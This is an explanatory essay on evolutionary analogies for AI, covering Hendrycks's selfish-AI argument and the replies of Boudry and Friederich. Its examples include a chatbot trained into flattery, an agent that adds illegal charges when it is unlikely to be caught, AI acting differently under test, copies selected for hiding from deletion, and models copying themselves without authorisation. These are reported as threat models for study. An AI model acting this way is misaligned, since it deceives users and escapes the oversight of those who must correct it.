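# Evolution as a model for AI optimised for measurable success

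## Selection, fitness and the two ways AI is compared with evolution

Natural selection makes inherited traits more or less common in a population, depending on how many offspring the organisms carrying them leave. Writers have applied the idea to machines since the 1860s, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence now use it to argue about how AI systems will develop. Biological selection keeps whatever reproduces, while AI companies train systems to score well and keep the ones that sell. If the two processes are similar enough, what biologists know about natural selection may help predict how AI systems come to differ from what their makers intended.

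People who compare AI with evolution can mean two different things, and they often shift between them. One is that AI systems compete with each other as organisms do. The other is that evolution resembles the training of a single AI system, with humans corresponding to the trained system.

### Natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ from one another (variation). Their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness). Parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same (heredity). The population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

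The peppered moth meets all three. It has a pale speckled form and a dark one, and a single gene determines which colour a moth inherits. When soot blackened British trees during the industrial revolution, dark moths became harder for birds to spot and grew common. Cleaner air reversed the advantage. The biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths in a Cambridgeshire garden over six years and recorded which were still there four hours after sunrise. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results after his death in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012), and estimated that the daily survival of dark moths was about 9% lower than that of pale ones. Between 2001 and 2007, the dark share of the local population fell from 12% to 1%.

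Lewontin's conditions are general enough to apply to software. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so genes aren't required. They don't require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. A variant's share in the next round is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. Suppose a variant starts at 10% of the population and leaves three copies of itself for every two that its rivals leave. Its share rises to 14%, then 20%, then 27%, and reaches about 86% after ten rounds.

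The conditions have loopholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several, including a population that satisfies Lewontin's wording but never changes because it sits at a stable mix of types. The philosopher Samir Okasha describes a subtler one that matters for AI. Even if a trait brings more offspring and offspring resemble their parents on average, the trait may not spread if the parents with many offspring aren't the ones whose offspring resemble them. For example, developers might copy a popular model widely but retrain each copy until little of the original is left, while copying an unpopular one faithfully. The popular model's traits may then become no more common, despite its popularity.

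Variation can fail too. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found in experiments that a language model can reproduce itself with heritable variation and that selection improves how well it replicates. But such a model can set its own mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do. It then copies itself perfectly and stops evolving.

Natural selection has no aim. In a textbook passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Natural selection and evolution* (2011), the biologist Douglas Futuyma writes that selection can no more have a goal than erosion has "the goal of forming canyons". The usual phrase about selection "acting on" organisms is shorthand for some variants leaving more copies than others, which changes the mix of variants. Selection does not necessarily make organisms more complex, either. Tapeworms lost most of their ancestors' equipment as they became successful parasites.

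Fitness also describes results. It is how much a variant contributes to the next round, which for an organism means offspring and for an AI system means copies, computing power or influence. Gregory (2009) stresses in *Understanding Natural Selection* that the word has nothing to do with strength or stamina, and that a trait that is fit today can become unfit when the environment changes, as the dark moths' wings did. Selection also can't make a trait more common just because it might be useful someday. AI development already looks different in this respect, since a company can shelve its best-selling model because it expects trouble next year.

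An old objection to defining fitness by results is that "survival of the fittest" then explains nothing, because the fittest are by definition those that leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* says philosophers of biology usually reply by treating fitness as a propensity, like fragility. Just as a fragile glass may never break, an organism likely to have many offspring may, through bad luck, have none. The expected number of offspring is still not an adequate measure of fitness, because variation from year to year also affects growth. A line whose members each have two offspring every year multiplies by four every two years, while a line that alternates between one and three multiplies only by three, although both average two a year.

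The same caution applies to software. A chatbot may have spread widely because it was first, lucky or free, so its spread doesn't show that it was fit in any useful sense. An evolutionary explanation has to establish which feature of the chatbot made it likely to spread and whether its successors inherited that feature.

### Training and the score

A modern AI system is a neural network, which turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a score and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve that score, rather than setting the weights by hand.

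In gradient training, the basic method, the algorithm takes a passage of text, hides the next word and has the language model assign a probability to every possible next word. The error is large if the real next word got a low probability. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each weight would reduce the error, and the algorithm moves all the weights slightly in those directions. The new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old weights, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. The algorithm repeats this with new passages, through trillions of words.

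Reinforcement learning does not need a known right answer. The system does something, such as writing a program or replying to a customer, and receives a number called the reward. The algorithm then makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. For example, if a model writes eight versions of a program and three pass an automatic test, training shifts the weights so that programs like those three come up more often. With neural networks this shift is usually a gradient step, so the two methods overlap, but they differ in where the score comes from.

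In both cases the algorithm responds only to the score. *Measured success* is the score, reward, sales or approval by which people train or choose a system. *Intended value* is what those people want from the system, whether or not they can measure it. For example, whether a program passes its tests is close to whether it works, but isn't the same. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when people optimise hard for a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they care about.

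Suppose developers train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, and a user pastes in a weak business plan. Honest criticism might protect the user's savings, but praise is more likely to get a thumbs-up. Over many such conversations, training makes praise more likely, so the ratings rise while the advice gets worse. This can happen without the chatbot wanting anything or the developers being careless. Ratings probably did track helpfulness reasonably well before anyone trained on them.

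### Two comparisons

Both comparisons with evolution are about this gap between measured success and intended value, but they match the parts of evolution to different things in AI.

| | AI systems as competitors | Evolution as a training process |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | An AI system, or the firm that makes it | The network as it stands at some point in training; at the end, the finished system, for which humans are the model |
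| Offspring | Copies in use, and later versions that inherit weights, data or design | The network after the next adjustment |
| Fitness | How many copies, how much computing power and how much influence carry over to the next round | The training score |
| Selector | Buyers, developers and investors; or nobody, where systems spread without anyone choosing them | The training algorithm, applying a score that developers set |

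In the competition analogy, AI systems or their makers compete, and the variants that spread prevail. The worry is that, across a population, systems that are good at spreading may crowd out systems that are good for people, whatever any one developer would have preferred. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this pressure will favour selfish systems. Much depends on whether people decide which systems get copied (the bottom row of the table). In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and choose which systems to copy, much as they breed dogs or cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread and compete without people making that choice. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions in either scenario, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum that does little to show how closely a process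 resembles selection in the wild.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the competition analogy with a small experiment in which populations of twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions for money. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts. The setup therefore had variation in the prompts, heredity through copying, and differential fitness through bankruptcy.

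In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (roughly, each word or piece of a word) they wrote. They began by using about 309 tokens per question, enough to bankrupt an agent within five rounds. Token use fell to 160, and accuracy fell to 10%, because a model that writes out less of its working gets more sums wrong. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

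No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so none could have been plotting. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which removal and copying were random, to check whether the rewording alone was changing the agents. Accuracy in that version drifted from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the climb to 94% came from the rewording and not from selection. The collapse to 10% is the more convincing result because it ran against that drift. The experiment is still artificial, since its payment rule ignored whether the answers were right, and real buyers would presumably notice wrong ones. But it does establish that Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet with current AI, and that a trait the payment rule ignores can collapse because it is tied to one the rule rewards.

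The training analogy concerns the aims a single AI system ends up with. It compares the training process to evolution and the trained system to the human species. The training score corresponds to inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through its effects on the reproduction of relatives. The usual example is contraception. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they use their intelligence to avoid it. If training works similarly, an AI system might score very well and still have aims that differ from both the score and what its developers intended.

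This can happen without rival systems or a market. A market could also fill up with harmful systems even if each one turned out exactly as its maker intended. Evidence for one analogy is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. The vocabulary of selection also fits the training analogy less well. Gradient training keeps one network and adjusts it, so "offspring" is a strained word for the adjusted network.

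### Three levels of selection

"Selection" of AI happens at three levels, with different selectors and very different speeds.

The fastest form of selection happens inside a training run. An algorithm repeatedly scores the network's outputs and adjusts its weights, and no person looks at more than a tiny sample of those steps. The algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that a developer would have objected to on sight.

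Selection between model versions is slower and more deliberate. Developers train several candidates, test them, talk to them, release one and build its successor on the same weights, data or design. This line of descent is called a lineage. Developers can reject a model for reasons the scores don't capture, such as because it seems evasive or its answers read oddly. But if they habitually pick whichever version scores highest on benchmarks, their choice is not much better than the algorithm's.

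Customers, investors and regulators select among products and firms. A company whose product sells can afford more computing power for its next model, while one whose product fails may never build another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes lineages as replicating through deployment and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and competing for computing power, capital and attention. Firms also borrow from rivals as well as from their own past models, and Boudry and Friederich point out that selection weakens as lines of descent mix.

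Biologists have long known that selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the example of a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, in which abnormal hereditary particles multiply at the expense of normal ones. A fungus with only abnormal particles dies. Selection between fungi therefore counters the advantage these particles have within each fungus, and the two pressures balance.

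Something like this could happen to the flattering chatbot. Training on ratings makes flattery more common, and staff who test the model before release may notice and send it back. But if customers also prefer to be flattered, the staff have to resist both the market and the effects of training. It is fair to ask anyone who argues that AI will or won't drift whether staff can do that for long.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats the two levels separately in the mathematics. One set of theorems identifies which differences between states of the world a single model has to register to predict its training text as well as possible. The model can lose differences that never affect that text, even if they matter once it is in use. Competition between models, or further training, can restore the lost distinctions,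 but that result also assumes that lineages vary, pass on their traits and differ in success. These are Lewontin's conditions for the population, and they don't follow from the fact that each model was trained. Dalla Riva checked the mathematics on very small networks, so the results are a guide to the logic more than to the behaviour of commercial systems.

### Butler, Farmer and Belin

The comparison between machines and organisms is almost as old as Darwin's theory. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, the botanist Asa Gray may have been the first to make it in print. In 1860, a year after *On the Origin of Species*, he described boat designs going out of use like species going extinct.

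Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, took it much further in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press in June 1863. Butler, who signed the letter "Cellarius", predicted that machines would come to "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He argued that selection for usefulness to human beings had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. This is the breeder scenario, but Butler still thought it would end in human subjection, because people kept choosing to make machines more powerful and to spend more of their lives tending them.

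Butler also took some comfort from machines' dependence on people. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young, so Butler thought it reasonable to expect that they "will treat us kindly", much as people look after their livestock. (Butler counts this treatment, including being eaten, as a net benefit to the animals.) This reassurance held only while people controlled how machines reproduced, and Butler allowed that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, but Lo and Zhao took the argument from dependence seriously enough to build a formal model to find out when it holds.

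The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin revived the subject in *Artificial Life* (1991), when computers had made it less fanciful. They forecast that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that reproduce and evolve into new forms. They expected this evolution to be partly Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Biology doesn't work like that, but engineering can, because a designer who learns something useful can write it straight into the next model. Change therefore comes much faster than it would through random mutation.

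Farmer and Belin's nearest example was the computer virus. It could copy itself, but nearly every random change broke it, so viruses improved mainly because programmers rewrote them. They expected artificial life to depend on humans at first too, with people editing its "genomes" for commercial purposes, as they already did with the blueprints of cars. Control over the editing could later pass to the products. Economic and political pressure would push their abilities to the human level or beyond, and they might then compete with humans. Farmer and Belin worried most about military uses, because self-reproducing weapons, once in place, might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone agreed to try.

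## The case that competition will favour selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the AIs that gain the most influence will tend to be selfish. On this view, it wouldn't help much if some developers built altruistic systems, because other developers' less altruistic ones would displace them.

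### Why selection would act on AI

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions and thinks AI development easily meets all three. He expects variation, with many AI systems rather than one, because armies, banks and private users want different things from them. Heredity holds even when a company trains a new model from scratch, because the company usually reuses the design, data and training environments that worked last time.

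As for differential fitness, people will adopt AIs that are cheap and accurate. They may also adopt one that only appears useful, or keep one because it is hard to remove. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and another that a company has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second persists even if nobody prefers it.

Hendrycks therefore treats the existence of selection as settled and asks how strong it will be. That depends on how many different AIs there are, how fast they change and how hard their makers compete. A company might start by having staff check every advertisement its AI writes. After a year without a serious mistake, it might drop the checks as a waste of money, and later give the AI vaguer instructions, then a bank account, then the power to hire and fire. Rivals that kept paying for human checks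 would lose business. In war the pressure could be much stronger. In Hendrycks's example, leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war if only the enemy uses them, so they might well accept the risk.

His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which later taught itself chess by playing against itself, was far more capable and far harder to understand. Language models had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This history shows companies giving up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because customers can tolerate a program that nobody understands more easily than one that ignores instructions.

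### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, this causes a quarter of cub deaths. Lions know nothing about genes, but a gene that made them care for all cubs equally would still lose out to the killers' genes.

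Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour broadly. An AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed qualifies, even if it has no idea what a human is, and so would a power loom that put weavers out of work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. The prediction that selfish AIs will prevail therefore covers everything from ordinary automation to systems that deceive their owners, and good evidence that automation will spread is not good evidence that deceptive systems will.

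Hendrycks's separate reason for expecting the worse kinds is that scruples limit an agent's options. An AI told "never break the law" has to pass up every profitable illegal act. One told "don't get caught breaking the law" can behave identically most of the time and take the illegal option when it is safe. Over many decisions, the second should do better. In the extreme case, AIs that can edit their own values would do best by valuing only their own spread, and any AI that kept other values would lose ground to them. Hendrycks calls this "fitness convergence".

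### A firm chooses between two agents

Suppose a home-repair company is choosing between two AI agents to handle its quotes and billing. Each would process 1,000 jobs a month at a profit of $100 per job, or $100,000. On 20 of those jobs, the agent could add an illegal hidden charge of $1,000. Only the less scrupulous agent does this, and it does so every time, which brings in another $20,000. Regulators catch one hidden charge in twenty and fine the company $10,000 for it, so the less scrupulous agent makes $110,000 a month, 10% more than the other.

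Suppose also that companies copy agents in proportion to the profit each one makes, and that the less scrupulous kind starts with 10% of the market. Its share reaches 50% after 23 rounds of copying and 90% after 46, which is a little under four years if each round takes a month.

If regulators catch three in twenty hidden charges instead of one in twenty, the fines come to $30,000 and the less scrupulous agent makes only $90,000. After 23 rounds, its share falls from 10% to about 1%.

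Lewontin's conditions hold in both versions. What changed is whether cheating pays. Hendrycks appeals to an equation by the geneticist George Price, which makes the point exactly. When copies are faithful, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is a trait, w is fitness, a bar marks an average, and the covariance measures how far the trait and fitness go together. Let z be 1 for an agent that cheats and 0 for one that doesn't, so that z̄ is the share of cheats. With lax enforcement the covariance is positive and the share rises by about 0.9 percentage points in the first round. With stricter enforcement it is negative and the share falls by about the same amount. Showing that AIs vary in fitness does not settle the sign for any particular trait. The premise that carries Hendrycks's conclusion is that selfishness pays, after subtracting whatever people notice and punish.

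Hendrycks could answer that the agent in the second version is bad at cheating. A cleverer one would add the hidden charge only when the gain exceeded the expected fine. Stricter enforcement would make it behave well most of the time but would not make it less willing to cheat. This agent never does worse than the scrupulous one, provided that it judges the risks correctly and nobody treats it differently for being willing to cheat. The second condition is a big assumption, because customers may pay extra for an agent they can trust, and developers may reject a model if they can tell what it would do unobserved.

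Hendrycks doubts that people will be able to tell which AIs are selfish. Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, and an AI that recognises a test could do something similar. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on why thousands of generations of punishment have not rid human societies of bullies and cheats. Many people with such tendencies restrain themselves when they might be caught, and pass the tendencies on to their children.

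In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had made a verbal argument where biologists and economists would have built a model. Cowen wanted a model with two assumptions he thought Hendrycks had neglected. The first is that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people don't look for ruthless assistants. The second is that people can set terms for AIs as employers do for staff. In the standard economic theory of such contracts, an employer can get ideal work from an agent that is indifferent to risk, and somewhat less from one that dislikes it. If AIs shirked completely, people would stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

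Cowen's request was reasonable, because changing one number, the detection rate, can reverse the outcome for the home-repair company. Researchers, including Lo and Zhao, have since built formal models of competition among AIs and between AIs and people.

Hendrycks discusses people as selectors, mostly in an appendix. He argues that managers who pick the most profitable agent because their companies would otherwise fail are passing on the market's pressure, whatever they would prefer. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and suggests that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. His argument fits a company with thin margins better than one that dominates its market. It also doesn't establish what the market rewards, which might be reliability. Boudry and Friederich think the distinction between artificial and natural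 selection matters a great deal, and compare AI development to domestication.

### Kinship and reciprocity

Animals are not always selfish. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they would not make AIs kind to people.

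Kin selection favours helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Under a rule the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the two individuals are related, b is how many offspring the recipient gains, and c is how many the helper loses. For full siblings r is one half, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Relatedness between a person and an AI is effectively zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough. Kin selection would make AIs favour each other, because r is close to one between two copies of the same AI. Hendrycks remarks that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and wouldn't want AIs to treat them the way people treat cows.

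Reciprocity can make even selfish individuals cooperate. One animal helps another that is likely to return the favour, or helps in public and gains a reputation that brings help from others. Both depend on each side having something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens have little to give them. AIs that need people to supply electricity and repairs would have a reason to cooperate, as Butler reassured his readers in 1863. But Hendrycks expects that reason to last only until AIs can do everything better themselves.

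Group selection, in which cooperative groups outcompete quarrelsome ones, has the same weakness. A group of people and AIs would lose to a group of only AIs unless the people contributed something. Chimpanzees that are generous within their own troop can be vicious towards other troops. Hendrycks accepts that very intelligent AIs might reason their way to morality. But that would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He considers it foolish to bet on all of these being true.

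The argument about kinship is hard to fault as biology, and the one about reciprocity is plausible for AIs that no longer need anyone. But neither has much bearing on the period when people still decide which AIs to copy. During that period, an AI doesn't need a shared ancestor or a favour in return to gain from being helpful, because people copy it for its helpfulness. Hendrycks's pessimism about altruism therefore depends on people losing control over which AIs are copied.

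### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, examines how that might happen. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, and they think such systems may soon emerge from current trends. The terms "breeder scenario" and "ecosystem scenario" are theirs. They argue that in the ecosystem scenario, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

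One of their examples is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how self-replicating programs competed there for memory and processor time, with no goal set by Ray. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also emerged, and cheats invaded them. Tierra is good evidence that selfishness can evolve without being programmed in. But its programs could copy themselves from the start, so it doesn't show how AI would get from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario.

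Müller and colleagues propose that attempts to control reproduction could themselves drive the change. Unless the control is perfect, it will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's own institute. The analogy is with antibiotic resistance. Imagine a million bacteria, ten of which can resist a drug. The drug leaves a hundred alive, including those ten, so the resistant share rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the patient takes the same drug again, nearly every bacterium left will be resistant.

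A company that hunts down unauthorised copies of an AI could have the same effect. The copies it misses will tend to be those that are good at hiding. If they pass on whatever helped them hide, the next copies will be harder to find. The better the company is at deleting ordinary copies, the greater the advantage of hiding, unless it deletes every copy.

For selection to favour escape, an escaped AI has to be able to keep copying itself, and it has to have escaped because of something its copies inherit, not through luck or a careless employee. Bacteria reproduce without help, but AI has so far depended on people for its hardware and upkeep. The April paper acknowledged that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. By July, in a published exchange with Boudry, its authors were citing an experiment in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in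 the host computers.

Müller and colleagues also think that the breeder scenario can undermine itself. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Thousands of years of breeding have therefore left livestock easier to control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and a model that is better at planning is also better at getting around the people in charge of it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

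The contrast with livestock is the most original part of their case, but it assumes that ability and controllability conflict strongly enough to matter. Developers can select for both at once, as people did when they bred large guard dogs that obey their owners. If the two traits do conflict, selecting for both will reduce ability somewhat, and the argument then depends on whether a company under competitive pressure will accept that loss. Hendrycks's argument depended on a similar premise.

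Müller and colleagues don't think AI has to reach human level to be dangerous. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes their view that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point". The rabies virus has five genes and no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. People also have weaknesses, such as a taste for sugar, and Müller and colleagues point out that current language models can already exploit the desire for affection and attention. Harm can also occur without manipulation. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life simply by thriving and releasing oxygen.

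Rabies shows that a manipulator can be much simpler than its victim. But the virus had an enormous number of generations to evolve ways of manipulating its hosts, and every transmission counted as a success. An AI would need either a comparable amount of selection or a faster way to learn how to manipulate.

Müller and colleagues think that AI has several faster ways to evolve. One is the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin foresaw, in which later versions inherit what earlier ones learned. Developers can also merge the weights of two models, or plug in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a skill. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated species. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) relays the paper's further suggestion that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate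 the code. Hendrycks adds that an AI generation could last minutes, while a human one takes about twenty years.

Fast copying doesn't guarantee fast selection, though. A company can copy a model in minutes, but it may take customers months to find out which version serves them better. Selection can only go as fast as differences between variants show up in results. It would speed up if companies used automatic tests to choose between variants, or if the variants competed directly for computing power.

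### Proposed remedies

Hendrycks proposes a combination of safeguards, on the grounds that each has holes but the holes may not line up. Several of them concern the individual AI:

- Developers could give it a "moral parliament", which simulates a negotiation among moral theories. A theory that people think 40% likely to be right would get 40% of the delegates.
- An artificial conscience, separate from the rest of the system, could veto unacceptable actions.
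- Researchers could build tools that inspect a network for signs of deception, perhaps using other networks to do the searching.

For whole populations of AIs, Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, in which many AIs would band together against any one that tried to seize power. The obvious danger is that they might band together against people instead. He also wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aircraft, but without waiting for disasters to happen first. He closes by recommending support for safety research, no rights for AIs for several decades, and cooperation between companies and countries to end the competition between them. This cooperation matters most if his argument is right, because he expects competition to weaken the other safeguards.

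Müller and colleagues concentrate on reproduction. They would require human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself, track the origins of adapters and merged models, and test routinely for deception in a way that puts deceptive systems at a disadvantage. Szathmáry's institute says in its summary that human control over reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". That follows from the comparison with antibiotics, but it is a very demanding standard for software, especially when some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

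A less absolute approach would be to use several overlapping controls on AI, much as doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one is unlikely to resist the others. This could work if escaping one control didn't help a system escape the next. It would work less well against a system that is good at deception in general, which might defeat several controls together. Regulators would also have to decide which systems need such controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in policy until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

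## The case that AI is bred by people and need not turn selfish

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too and has mostly produced animals that are gentle with people. They think the outcome depends on who or what does the selecting, and they see no reason to expect selfish AI systems by default as long as people choose which ones to copy.

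### Darwinian spaces

Their framework comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a feature that populations have to different degrees, such as how accurately their members copy themselves. Clear cases of natural selection, including most animal populations, sit close together, and marginal cases lie further out. Empires are marginal because successful ones expand at the expense of weak ones but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

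Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. A cell copying its DNA initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce the error rate to one in ten billion or less. A computer can copy an AI model's weights without error, so copying alone may produce no new variants. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether he expects variation to come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by developers.

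Engineers can also take larger steps than natural selection can. Biologists often picture evolution as movement across a landscape in which height stands for fitness. If the landscape is smooth, a small change in an organism makes a small difference to its fitness, and a population can climb gradually. Engineers can jump to a distant point because they have some idea of what they will find there. Aircraft designers, for instance, use their knowledge of aerodynamics instead of trying out wings at random. Some AI development is more gradual. Boudry acknowledges in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers already use repeated rounds of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models.

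Animals inherit their traits almost entirely from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow from each other and publish models that anyone can build on. Boudry and Friederich think that mixing lineages this much weakens natural selection. Müller and colleagues instead expect merged models and shared components to speed evolution up. The spread of antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria favours their view, because it shows that sharing lets a successful trait spread beyond the lineage where it arose, even if it blurs the competition between lineages.

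Boudry and Friederich treat direction by intelligent agents as the most important dimension. People can influence which variants arise and which survive, and the second influence matters more. Mutations are as random in dogs as in wolves, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce.

AI development therefore differs from evolution in the wild in all four ways, but only the last bears directly on selfishness. Perfect copying would preserve a selfish AI as accurately as a helpful one, and a large design change could make a system better or worse for people.

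### Blind selection and dog breeding

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". To argue that AI development already involves natural selection, he relies on Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers bred poodles as well as wild moths. But his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from animals that evolved without anyone choosing among them. The claim about selfishness holds for this blind kind of selection, so it applies to AI only if AI evolves blindly too.

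Charles Darwin drew the same distinction. *On the Origin of Species* opens with breeders, partly to show how much selection can achieve, and then argues that nature can do the same without a breeder. But Darwin also wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", while nature selects only for the good of the organism.

Variation, heredity and differential fitness have made dogs less selfish. Breeders of many kinds of dog have wanted meekness and obedience, and an aggressive dog often leaves no descendants because people kill it or prevent it from mating. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems qualify easily, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

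AI that is "domesticated" in this sense can still be dangerous. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to its owner. If an army selected AI systems for how efficiently they killed, those systems would be fully domesticated. Boudry and Friederich claim only that domesticated AI will have the traits its selectors choose, and that selectors will seldom choose selfishness. They add that even governments in an arms race want weapons that obey them.

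The two sides also mean different things by selfishness. Hendrycks's definition is broad enough to cover a power loom. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish in the full sense only if it understands its own situation and wants to continue existing regardless of what its designers want. They find the looser usage misleading for domesticated things. One could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as using floppy ears to manipulate people, but it is simpler to say that people like floppy ears. Some of Hendrycks's predictions could therefore come true without contradicting theirs. An AI that people adopt because it flatters them might be selfish by his definition but not theirs.

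Hendrycks can't infer selfishness directly from Lewontin's conditions, but he also argues separately that a company under pressure will pick whichever agent makes the most money, including one that cheats when it can get away with it. To answer that argument, Boudry and Friederich have to show that competition doesn't push the people selecting agents into choosing badly.

### Aviation, nuclear power and AI

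One argument for this view draws on older technologies. Airlines have competed fiercely for decades while flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics expected competing operators to cut corners. Hendrycks himself accepts that competition can make technologies safer.

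The market rewarded safety in both aviation and nuclear power, but other factors contributed a lot. A plane crash is immediate and public, and it kills the airline's own customers. In a 2025 post about his paper with Friederich, Boudry attributes nuclear power's safety record mainly to public fear of radiation, which led to very strict rules. Buyers have much less reason to punish a company when the harm falls on strangers and is easy to hide, as with Volkswagen's emissions. How well AI markets select for safety will depend on how visible the harm is and whether the person choosing the product is the one harmed.

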